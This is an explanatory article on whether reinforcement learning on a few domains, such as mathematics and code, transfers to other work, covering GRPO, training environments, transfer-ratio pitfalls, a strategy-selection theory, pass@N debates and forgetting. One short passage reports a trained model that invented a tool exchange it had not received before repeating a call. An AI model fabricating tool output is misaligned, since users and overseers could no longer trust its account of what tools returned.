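# Does reinforcement learning on a few domains transfer, or does progress need ever more training environments?

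## Reinforcement learning environments and the question of transfer

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the system so that the behaviour behind good scores becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, apply it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a vast body of writing. Much recent progress has come from one variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check produces the score. For example, the check may compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run tests on a program.

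Developers can reliably check a model's work on only some of the tasks that people want done. A laboratory may train a model on competition problems and software bugs, while its customers ask for help with a tax return or a hospital rota. Transfer is the extent to which skill carries over from trained tasks to untrained ones. If transfer is strong, a few well-made environments could improve models on a wide range of work, but if it is weak, developers must build an environment for nearly every kind of work, and how fast they can build them limits progress.

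### One training step

A training step begins with a prompt, such as a geometry problem. The model writes several separate attempts, which differ because it picks each word or word fragment at random according to probabilities it computes. A grader scores every attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

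"Better" here means better than the other attempts at the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this comparison under the name group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a widely used method. Each attempt receives an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one −0.58, so the two positive advantages balance the six negative ones. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. The choice of 1 and 0 doesn't affect the advantages. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University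 and others, gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages.

In the basic form of the method, every word of an attempt receives the same advantage, so the update strengthens whatever the model did on the way to a correct answer, whether that was a trick that fits only this problem or a general habit such as checking the result. Transfer depends on which of these the training favours. *CoRPO* (2025) also points out that the method scores an attempt against the others in its group, not against correctness. Where a grader gives partial credit, training therefore makes a poor attempt more likely if the rest of its group was worse.

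A model learns nothing from a task it always fails. All eight scores are 0, so none differs from the mean and the weights do not change. The same happens with a task it always solves, where all eight scores are 1. *DAPO* therefore discards such prompts and keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. This saves computation, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that it biases training toward problems of medium difficulty, because most hard prompts are discarded when the number of attempts is fixed. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success in 85% of cases. With 64 attempts, the figure falls to 27%.

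Builders of training tasks aim for this window. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at laboratories and specialist start-ups. Several said that a task should have a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Tasks become less useful as the model improves, so even a developer whose training transferred perfectly would need a supply of harder ones.

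### Environments, tasks, graders and domains

An environment consists of the actions a model can take and the setting that determines their effects. A task is a goal within an environment, together with a grader that scores the model's attempt. The grader may be a test, a program, or another model that grades the attempt against a list of criteria. A domain is a group of tasks that share subject matter and form, such as competition mathematics or web shopping.

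Barber and Denain describe two environments that show how the parts fit together. The first is a code repository, frozen at a point when some of its tests fail. The model can read files, edit them and run commands. Its task is to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests. The second is a copy of Excel. The task might be to build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. A repository often has only one task because repositories are easy to set up, while a copied application may support hundreds. A claim that a company trained on "a thousand environments" therefore means little unless we know which kind was counted.

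Researchers use the terms "environment" and "task" loosely, but *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines them more strictly. An environment is a set of rules covering what the model can do, how the world responds, what the model observes and what feedback it receives. A task specifies a goal, constraints, a starting state and a test of success without changing those rules. Making fifty different pivot tables in one spreadsheet program is therefore fifty tasks in one environment, while a second spreadsheet program with different commands and menus is a second environment in the same domain. Two programs with different code count as the same environment if they respond identically to everything an agent might try, so many easily produced variations do not count as new environments.

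Training began with the tasks that were easiest to grade. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Many mathematics problems hardly need an environment, because the model only has to reason and reply. Coding required a working computer, and newer coding environments add the project trackers and code-hosting sites that engineers use. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that training had started with mathematics contests, then moved to code and then to many other tasks (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

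Office work is a main area of growth for training environments, and companies now sell environments for tasks such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides from a brief. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a product from the data company Surge AI that simulates an entire customer-support organisation, with more than 2,500 records of 14 types and 23 tools for working with them. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do not transfer as well to other capabilities. The founder sells environments and was giving an impression rather than a measurement, but this view is one reason spending has moved towards office work.

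### Four kinds of generalisation

Suppose a developer trains a model on simple formula and pivot-table tasks in one replica of a spreadsheet program. "Does it generalise?" could mean any of four things.

- **New tasks in the same environment:** the model gets a pivot table it has not seen, in the program it knows.
- **Harder tasks:** the program stays the same, but the job now takes thirty steps across several linked sheets.
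- **A new environment of a familiar kind:** the work is still spreadsheet work, in a program with different commands and different feedback.
- **A new domain:** the model must answer a legal question or repair a web server.

Results for these can differ widely within a single study, so a reader who sees only one can misjudge how well reinforcement learning generalises. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a simulated web shop. Training on only the easy shopping tasks raised its success on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Training on the full set of shopping tasks raised its average score in four other environments (a search tool, a household, a crafting game and a grid world) by 4.75 points.

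Much of the disagreement over transfer comes from this kind of mixing. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) observes that much of the reported evidence for generalisation concerns cases close to the training tasks. The paper also mixes categories in its own account of "in-domain" testing. It illustrates the term with a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay, which is a change of environment, but formally defines it as testing on unseen tasks within one environment.

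The workshop version of *Corecraft* reports that training a model in Surge AI's simulated company raised its success rate on new tasks there from 25.37% to 36.76%. Scores also rose by 7.4 points on a retail benchmark and by 4.5 points on a test of calling software functions. The paper presents these gains as generalisation beyond the training distribution. That description is correct, but the retail benchmark is also a simulation of customer service conducted with tools. The result is good evidence of transfer to new environments of a familiar kind, but it does not show whether the training improves a model's performance in a different field, such as chemistry.

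### Measuring transfer

The base model is the model before the training under study. Held-in gain is its improvement on new tasks from the trained domain or environment, and held-out gain is its improvement in domains or environments it did not train on. The transfer ratio is the held-out gain divided by the held-in gain. A ratio of 1 means the model improved as much on untrained work as on trained work, and 0 means it did not improve on untrained work at all. The ratio allows rough comparisons between experiments that used different models and tests, but it can be badly misleading, as three of the training runs by Xi and colleagues on the 7B model show.

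| Trained in | Held-in gain (points) | Held-out gain (points) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (web shopping) | +57.91 | +4.75 | 0.08 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search tool) | +14.93 | +5.91 | 0.40 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | +21.79 | −3.23 | −0.15 |

The ratio of held-out gain to held-in gain is five times as high for training on search as for training on shopping, almost entirely because the held-in gain on search is small. The held-out gains differ by little more than a point. A high starting score in the trained domain can also raise the ratio. A base model that already scores 90% there can gain at most 10 points, so even a modest improvement elsewhere yields a high ratio. A high starting score on the untrained tests hides transfer because it leaves little room for improvement.

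Near-zero baselines cause more trouble, especially when researchers use relative gains, which divide each improvement by the starting score. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a Transferability Index, which divides a model's relative gain in other areas by its relative gain in mathematics and expresses the result as a percentage. A model trained to imitate worked solutions in mathematics scored +741.5 for transfer to other reasoning, while a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems scored +79.6. But the first model had improved by less than 5 points in mathematics, against 26 for the second, so its index had a small denominator. Its numerator came almost entirely from one planning benchmark, where its score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, while its scores in coding and medical questions fell. The reinforcement-learning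 model improved on all four of the other reasoning benchmarks.

The measured amount of transfer also depends on the formula. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) compared gains in untrained languages with gains in English after the same English-only training, where a ratio above 1 means the untrained languages improved more. The ratio was 1.163 for relative gains, 0.732 for raw gains, and 0.396 for gains as a share of the available room for improvement.

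A baseline close to zero can also hide the effects of training. Liu and colleagues found that their starting model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and they excluded that test from the model's comparisons. A score of zero cannot fall, so it cannot show forgetting, in which training on some skills causes a model to lose others. It may not show progress either if the grader rewards only complete success.

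A negative ratio can make a larger loss look smaller. In the study by Huan and colleagues, two models trained by imitation got worse at tasks that call for little reasoning, such as following instructions. The one that lost about 25 points on average had an index of −41.2, while the one that lost about 17 points had an index of −250.2. The first model's index was closer to zero because it had gained more in mathematics. If both gains are negative, the ratio is positive even though training made the model worse. The ratio is safe to interpret only alongside the two gains and the starting scores.

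### Full transfer and no transfer

Suppose a developer's environments exercise ten of a hundred equally valuable skills, and training raises each of those ten by 30 points. With full transfer, a ratio of 1, the other ninety also rise by 30 points. The choice of skills would then hardly matter, and new environments would be worth building only as a source of harder tasks. With no transfer, the average gain over all hundred skills is 3 points, and only covering more skills can raise it. Demand for environments then grows with the variety of work that people want done, since each new kind of software or procedure requires more of them. Transfer can also be negative. At a ratio of −0.1, the ninety untrained skills would lose 3 points each, which would cancel nearly all of the benefit.

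Nobody in the debate fully holds either extreme, but positions lean towards one or the other. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) points out that companies are building environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this effort would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, so the laboratories paying for it must expect models to keep generalising poorly. Patel acknowledges that it may be more efficient to teach common tools once than to have every copy of a model learn them afresh, but thinks that most jobs depend on company-specific knowledge, which no environment will contain.

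In the interview with Patel, Amodei rejected the inference. He said Anthropic does not aim to teach every skill through reinforcement learning, any more than pretraining aimed to show a model every possible sentence. He compared the present stage to the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and generalised badly, and generalisation appeared when GPT-2 learned from a broad sweep of the web. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take a similar view in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, but they stress that skills from narrow training deteriorate quickly outside the settings a model has seen. They argue that training across thousands of diverse environments would produce models that adapt to entirely new tasks. Their company, Mechanize, builds such environments, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

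Amodei and Barnett and colleagues both expect the transfer ratio to rise with the breadth of training, and on their view demand for environments could be very large for a time and then decline. Both they and Patel would expect a low ratio after training in one web shop. Telling their views apart requires tracking held-out gain as the number and variety of environments grows.

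## How training on one task changes performance on another

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it to solve geometry problems also changes, to some degree, how it drafts a contract or writes a database query. No grader scored those other tasks during training, so the change may make the model better or worse at them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical model of when training on one task helps another and when it harms it.

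Any explanation of how training on one task affects another has to allow for the same training problems moving two models in opposite directions. Researchers trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On a test of calling software tools, Qwen's score fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

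The theory splits every answer into two steps. Given a prompt x, the language model picks a strategy z from a fixed list, such as "search every case" or "simplify the algebra", and then writes an answer y using that strategy. The probability of the whole response is the product of the two:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

The policy, π, is the set of probabilities with which the model acts. Each prompt x has a set of valid strategies, M(x), that can lead to a correct answer. On the training prompts, reinforcement learning makes valid strategies more likely and other strategies less likely. It also improves how well the model carries out valid strategies on those prompts, but most of the theory concerns which strategy the model chooses.

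Feature overlap carries the change to other prompts. The theory describes each prompt by a list of numbers, φ(x), called its features. The overlap between a new prompt x′ and a training prompt xᵢ is

c(x′, xᵢ) = ⟨φ(x′), φ(xᵢ)⟩ / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

It equals 1 if the two prompts have identical features and 0 if their features are unrelated, and it is negative if the features point in opposing directions. Theorem 4.1 then gives the probability of each strategy on the new prompt after training for a time t:

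πₜ(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × ∏ᵢ [πₜ(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

The trained model's probability of choosing strategy z on the new prompt is proportional to the base model's probability times one factor for each training prompt. Each factor is the amount by which training multiplied the probability of z on that training prompt, raised to the power of the overlap. The results are then rescaled so that the probabilities of all strategies add up to 1.

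Suppose the base model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, both on a single training problem and on a new one. A and B solve the training problem and C does not. Partway through training, C has dropped to 0.04 on the training problem, while A and B have risen to 0.6 and 0.36. The formula gives these probabilities on the new problem:

| Feature overlap | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
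| −0.5 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

A positive overlap helps if only B solves the new problem and hurts if only C does, and it hurts more the closer the two problems are in the model's features. Similarity between tasks therefore determines the size of the effect, but not whether it helps or hurts.

The theorem also describes where training ends up. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the base model, and the result covers the limit in which this penalty shrinks towards zero. For each strategy, add up the overlaps of all the training prompts that it solves. Call the strategies with the highest total S(x′). In the limit every other strategy disappears, and those in S(x′) keep their original proportions, so that

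probability of choosing a valid strategy on x′ = π₀(S(x′) ∩ M(x′) | x′) / π₀(S(x′) | x′)

In the example, with a positive overlap, S(x′) contains A and B, which together held 0.8 of the base model's probability. A rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, B rises to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and C falls to zero. If the new task needs B, and the model always executes B correctly, success rises from 0.3 to 0.375. If the task needs C, success falls from 0.2 to zero. B keeps its gain only if its total ties with A's. Adding another training problem with positive overlap that A solves and B does not would break the tie and reduce B's probability to zero too.

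### Where the assumptions strain

Real training meets the theorem's conditions only loosely. The theorem requires the features of the training prompts to be orthogonal, so no two training problems can overlap at all. Cheng and colleagues note that the result extends to linearly independent features, but this still requires at least as many feature dimensions as training problems, and they trained on 48,000 problems. The theorem also keeps the features fixed, whereas actual training changes how a model represents a prompt. Finally, it assumes that the base model gives every strategy on the list a nonzero probability, so training cannot add new ones.

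If training on one problem continued indefinitely, an overlap of 0.01 would lead to the same end state as an overlap of 1, because small advantages compound without bound. Developers stop after hundreds or thousands of steps, so the formula for partial training describes real runs better. Without a penalty, indefinite training leads to a different end state, in which the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategy the base model already favoured.

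To predict scores on a new task from the model's choice of method, the theory assumes that training doesn't change how well the model carries out each method there. If method B works 80% of the time, success in the example rises from 0.24 to 0.30. This assumption excludes a plausible form of transfer, since a model that has practised careful algebra may make fewer mistakes when it applies a familiar physics method.

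A more serious weakness is that nobody has measured the overlaps. The paper does not estimate them for Qwen or Gemma, so the theory can explain the split over tool use but did not predict it. The theory also has to use the word "strategy" very broadly to cover one failure. Asked to fetch five facts about axolotls, the base Qwen model issued a single correct call. The trained model issued the same call but did not stop there. It requested the tool's output, made up a further exchange and repeated the call, and the grader marked it wrong.

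### The strategies a model uses before and after training

Qwen's written solutions give more direct evidence that training changes how often the model uses each strategy. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the mathematics-trained model to each of 240 questions, drawn from six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Another language model described the strategy in each response and then grouped the descriptions, without being told which model had produced each response. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78).

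One programming problem is to find the smallest difference between two list entries that are at least a given number of positions apart. Of the base model's 16 responses, eight used binary search, six compared pairs of entries one by one, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 responses from the trained model used binary search.

Yet 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses, or 12.7%, followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On another programming question, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search. This may not be a new ability, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. The base model also used binary search on the question about list entries. A second batch of base responses would show how much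 of the 12.7% is due to chance.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They usually test this with pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If training only makes the model more reliable, its pass@1 should improve but its pass@256 should gain little. A model with new abilities should solve problems that its base model misses even after hundreds of attempts.

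Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models led when allowed one attempt, and the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. In one run they followed Qwen2.5-7B through training and tested it on competition problems it had not seen:

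| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Similarly, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a subset of about fifty programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

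A model that gets hundreds of tries at a numerical answer may guess it by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school-level mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used correct reasoning. They also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions and found that these were among its more probable outputs, though this test covered only two problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning had helped the models find solutions that the base models could already produce. Distillation, in which a smaller model imitates a stronger model's worked solutions, did better, with the distilled model they tested outperforming its base model at every number of attempts.

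*ProRL* (Mingjie Liu et al., 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that prolonged reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in a single model. The table compares Qwen3-14B-Base before and after they trained it on mathematics.

| Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| BoxNet (planning puzzles) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
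| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100.0% → 97.5% |

Several of these changes mean little. Each AIME set has 30 questions, and each change in pass@1024 comes from two of them. For three of those four questions, the result depended on one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so a model that varies its guesses across all the options will eventually get every question right, and a lower score may only mean that its guesses varied less. The rise on BoxNet is much larger, and the base model seldom succeeded on that task. According to Cheng and colleagues, *ProRL* also found its large gains mostly on tasks where the base model started low.

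Reweighting a model's existing strategies can either raise or lower pass@N at large N, because pass@N then depends heavily on problems that the model almost never solves. If a model has a 0.1% success rate on a problem, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. That chance rises to 99% if the success rate increases to 0.5%, and falls to 10% if the success rate drops to 0.01%. Pass@1 barely changes in either case. Pass@1024 can therefore rise without any new strategies, if some existing ones go from very rare to merely rare. *ProRL* can be right that models come to solve more problems within a given number of attempts, even if Yue and colleagues are right that the models already had the necessary strategies before training.

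Researchers agree less about why a solution disappears. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the loss to small samples. With unlimited attempts and a penalty for drifting from the base model, training would make a correct solution more likely on its own problem, however rare it was. Actual training uses only a handful of attempts per problem, and when the model rarely solves a problem, most groups of attempts contain no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep narrowing the range of solutions the model tries, so the rare solution may become even less likely before training ever samples it.

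If this account is right, more attempts per problem should prevent much of the damage. When Yue and colleagues raised the number from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved but the base model still overtook the trained one, though the run was short and so is weak evidence. The strategy model has no sampling error and still predicts losses on untrained problems, because training can favour strategies that do not work there.

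One programming problem from Cheng and colleagues fits the strategy model better. It asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, so working solutions were hardly too rare to sample. One of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training on a mixture of mathematics and code, Qwen failed every attempt because its programs ran out of time. Across all 377 programming problems, the trained model could no longer solve 22 that the base model could, and it solved 12 that the base model could not, even though pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

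More attempts and better weighting do little to help a model that never succeeds. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on five models in mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points relative to the base models. They then ran three rounds in which they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and returned to reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 finished 9.8 points above the base models. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a related theoretical result, that the probability a pretrained model assigns to good responses is necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed. A new environment therefore does little to teach a skill that the model never shows, unless demonstrations or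 further pretraining come first.

### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own attempts

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, tends to damage other skills more than reinforcement learning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) attribute the difference to how much each method changes the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. They measure this change by KL divergence, which is zero if two models give the same probabilities to every answer and grows as the probabilities become more different.

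In the earlier example, the base model picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and both A and B are correct. Of the many policies that are always correct, the closest to the base model keeps A and B in their existing proportions, at 0.625 and 0.375, and has a divergence from it of 0.22. A teacher who always demonstrates B pulls the model towards picking only B, which has a divergence of 1.20. Both policies are always correct on the trained task, but the second is much further from the base model.

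Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model's existing behavior because it trains on the model's own outputs. If the model produces one correct solution more often than another, training reinforces that solution more often, and the update mainly removes incorrect ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, this kind of training converges to the always-correct policy that diverges least from the starting model. One condition is that the available policies form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two available policies is also available. A neural network does not guarantee this.

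Researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on two models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. When the two methods reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had left earlier skills nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning had weakened them, most sharply in mathematics.

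A toy experiment isolated the cause. A small network learned to recognise clothing and handwritten digits, and then had to answer any even digit with some even digit and any odd digit with some odd one, a rule that can be satisfied in many ways. The network's divergence from its starting point, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. The corresponding figure for the language models was 71%. Training the network to imitate the correct answers calculated to be closest to its original outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Imitation therefore causes little forgetting if the examples stay close to what the model would already have done.

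*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on fresh attempts from the current model, not because it penalizes drifting from the base model. Removing that penalty made little difference in most of the paper's comparisons. Models trained on a fixed set of the original model's correct answers still forgot a good deal, but collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting.

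The failure of the fixed set fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which the original model's correct answers are the closest target. A likely reason is that a finite batch poorly represents all the answers the model might have given. Repeated training on the batch pulls the model towards those particular texts, and nothing corrects the drift.

Chen and colleagues also constructed a case in which reinforcement learning causes more forgetting than imitation. They represented a model by a single bell curve and trained it to move from old behaviour to new. When both methods had taught it the new behaviour equally well, reinforcement learning had lost 0.70 of the overlap with the old behaviour and imitation had lost 0.64. With two bell curves, one for existing knowledge and one already near the new task, reinforcement learning moved the second and left the first largely unchanged,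 while imitation lost 0.12 of the old overlap. The protection against forgetting thus depends on the model already having some behaviour near the target, much as learning from reward depends on the model sometimes succeeding.

A model that forgets less can still lose skills. The Qwen model that Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics got worse at following instructions and using tools. Training can remove a single habit that another task relies on even when average divergence stays small. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows why a shift on the new task damages old skills, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

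### Predictions about transfer

*RL's Razor* gives a reason to expect few large losses on untrained tasks, but not to expect gains. A model that changes little outside its training problems would have a transfer ratio near zero. A developer could then add environments one after another without much harm to performance on other tasks, but would still have to build each one.

If reinforcement learning mainly sharpens existing abilities, it should improve performance on other tasks by making the model more reliable. Training on mathematics might make a model check its work on a tax return, but it would not supply a tax rule that the model never learned. Greater reliability could still be a large improvement. In the run by Yue and colleagues, the base model could solve 69% of the test problems given 256 attempts, while the trained model solved 25 to 28% on the first try. For someone who wants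 one correct answer, closing that gap would be nearly as useful as a new ability. *ProRL* also suggests that short experiments may understate what training can achieve on both trained and untrained tasks.

The strategy model makes the most specific prediction, which concerns the mix of training tasks. In the running example, training on a problem that A and B solve eventually reduces C's probability to zero. If training also includes a problem that only C solves, and that overlaps equally with the new task, all three strategies are favored equally and the new task's probabilities return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a second such problem, C eventually displaces A and B, and performance collapses on any task that needs B. A broader set of environments should therefore improve transfer when it rewards the strategies that untrained tasks require, on problems that the model represents in a similar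 way. Adding more environments that all reward A would not protect B or C.

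## Training on mathematics or code and testing in other subjects

One direct way to measure transfer is to train a model on one subject and test it on single-reply questions from others. Several teams have done this since early 2025 with open models of up to 32 billion weights. Some concluded that training on mathematics improves performance in many other subjects, others that it improves only mathematics or even harms performance elsewhere. Much of this disagreement disappears when one compares results on the same tests and accounts for how answers are extracted from the model's replies. In such comparisons, mathematics, programming and science tend to improve together, whereas medicine, logic puzzles and instruction following gain little from training on any of those three.

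### Eighteen public models and three matched copies

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 public models with their base models. Most of the 18 had trained on mathematics, code or both. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive" reasoning, which meant answering questions on medicine, law and finance and checking claims against tables. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

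Results varied widely around these averages. Twelve of the 18 models lost accuracy outside their training subjects, but eight also lost accuracy inside them. Three models lost between 23 and 28 points each on other subjects. For the remaining 15, the average change was +1.3 points outside the training subjects and +1.2 inside them. The pattern doesn't depend entirely on those three, since the median model gained 1.7 points inside and lost 2.5 outside. Still, similar models could have very different results. One research group applied a recipe called Absolute Zero to several sizes of the same coding model. The version with 7 billion weights gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere, while the version with 14 billion gained 25 in programming and 24 elsewhere.

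Public models differ in their data, training methods and starting points, so Hu and colleagues also ran a matched experiment. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to imitate a much stronger model's reasoning, on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, one on programming and one on a mixture of other subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 points across everything else, a transfer ratio of −0.58. No copy made a statistically significant overall gain outside its own group of subjects.

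The loss after mathematics training came from knowledge questions, while programming scores rose. Programming training also lowered scores on knowledge questions. Training on the mixture of other subjects raised mathematics scores and left programming about the same. Hu and colleagues distinguish "structured" subjects, where a solution follows fixed logical steps, from "unstructured" ones, where a model must interpret documents or weigh conflicting evidence. They infer that skill transfers between structured subjects and from unstructured subjects to structured ones, but not from structured subjects to unstructured ones. The public models fit this pattern. Those trained only on code gained 9.5 points in programming and 15.4 in mathematics, while those trained on mathematics, code or both lost 0.3 points on knowledge questions.

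There is fairly good evidence that training on mathematics and training on programming help each other and do little for knowledge questions, but the evidence for transfer from unstructured subjects to structured ones is weaker. The copy trained on the mixture of subjects got significantly worse at the knowledge tests, so its progress in mathematics is hard to attribute to a skill it had acquired. Only four of the 18 public models were trained on something other than mathematics or code, and two of those were trained on finance.

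Some of the knowledge scores also look unreliable. Fino1-8B, one of the finance models, scored 3.3% before training and 1.3% after on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would get about a third of them right, so the grader probably could read almost none of the model's answers either time.

### Mathematics learned from rewards and by imitation

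Huan and colleagues reached a far more optimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and it gained 26 points in mathematics, 21 in other kinds of reasoning and 8 on tests that need little reasoning. Dividing 21 by 26 gives a transfer ratio of 0.8 for other reasoning. In 2026 Cheng, Huang and colleagues, whose theory of strategies appeared in the previous section, trained the same base model on the same collection of problems. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning in each study.

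| Test | Huan and colleagues | Cheng, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% → 55.7% | 14.3% → 33.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% → 57.7% | 42.4% → 47.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% → 40.6% | 29.4% → 35.3% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6% → 40.2% | 36.1% → 37.0% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% → 65.4% | 54.3% → 66.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% → 70.0% | 66.2% → 59.6% |
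| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% → 40.7% | 35.8% → 29.1% |

Both teams found gains in science and programming and very small ones on healthcare exams. Their results differ most on ACPBench. The two trained models finished within a point of each other, but the base model scored 10.7% in Huan and colleagues' study and 54.3% in the replication, so most of the original 55-point gain came from the low starting score. ACPBench accounted for two-thirds of the original study's total gain in other reasoning. Without it, the transfer ratio for science, programming and healthcare is 0.36 in the original study and 0.32 in the replication, even though the original model improved twice as much in mathematics. The replication used a slightly different set of mathematics tests.

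The original study found gains in following instructions and spotting invented facts, but the replication found losses in both. Nobody has traced the cause, though the gap in mathematics scores suggests that the training runs themselves differed, not just the scoring.

In both studies, imitating a stronger Qwen model's solutions again hurt performance in other subjects more than reinforcement learning did. In the replication, the imitating model scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% for reinforcement learning, but its score on LiveCodeBench fell from 29.4% to 18.8%. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that imitation did more harm than reinforcement learning in models trained only on mathematics, and that the gains from reinforcement learning outside mathematics were limited.

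Part of this apparent forgetting is a failure to answer in the expected format. HaluEval has yes-or-no questions, so a model that had lost all relevant knowledge could still score about 50% by guessing. One imitating model scored 2.3% in the original study, and another scored 0.0% in the replication. Scores that low suggest the grader could not interpret the replies.

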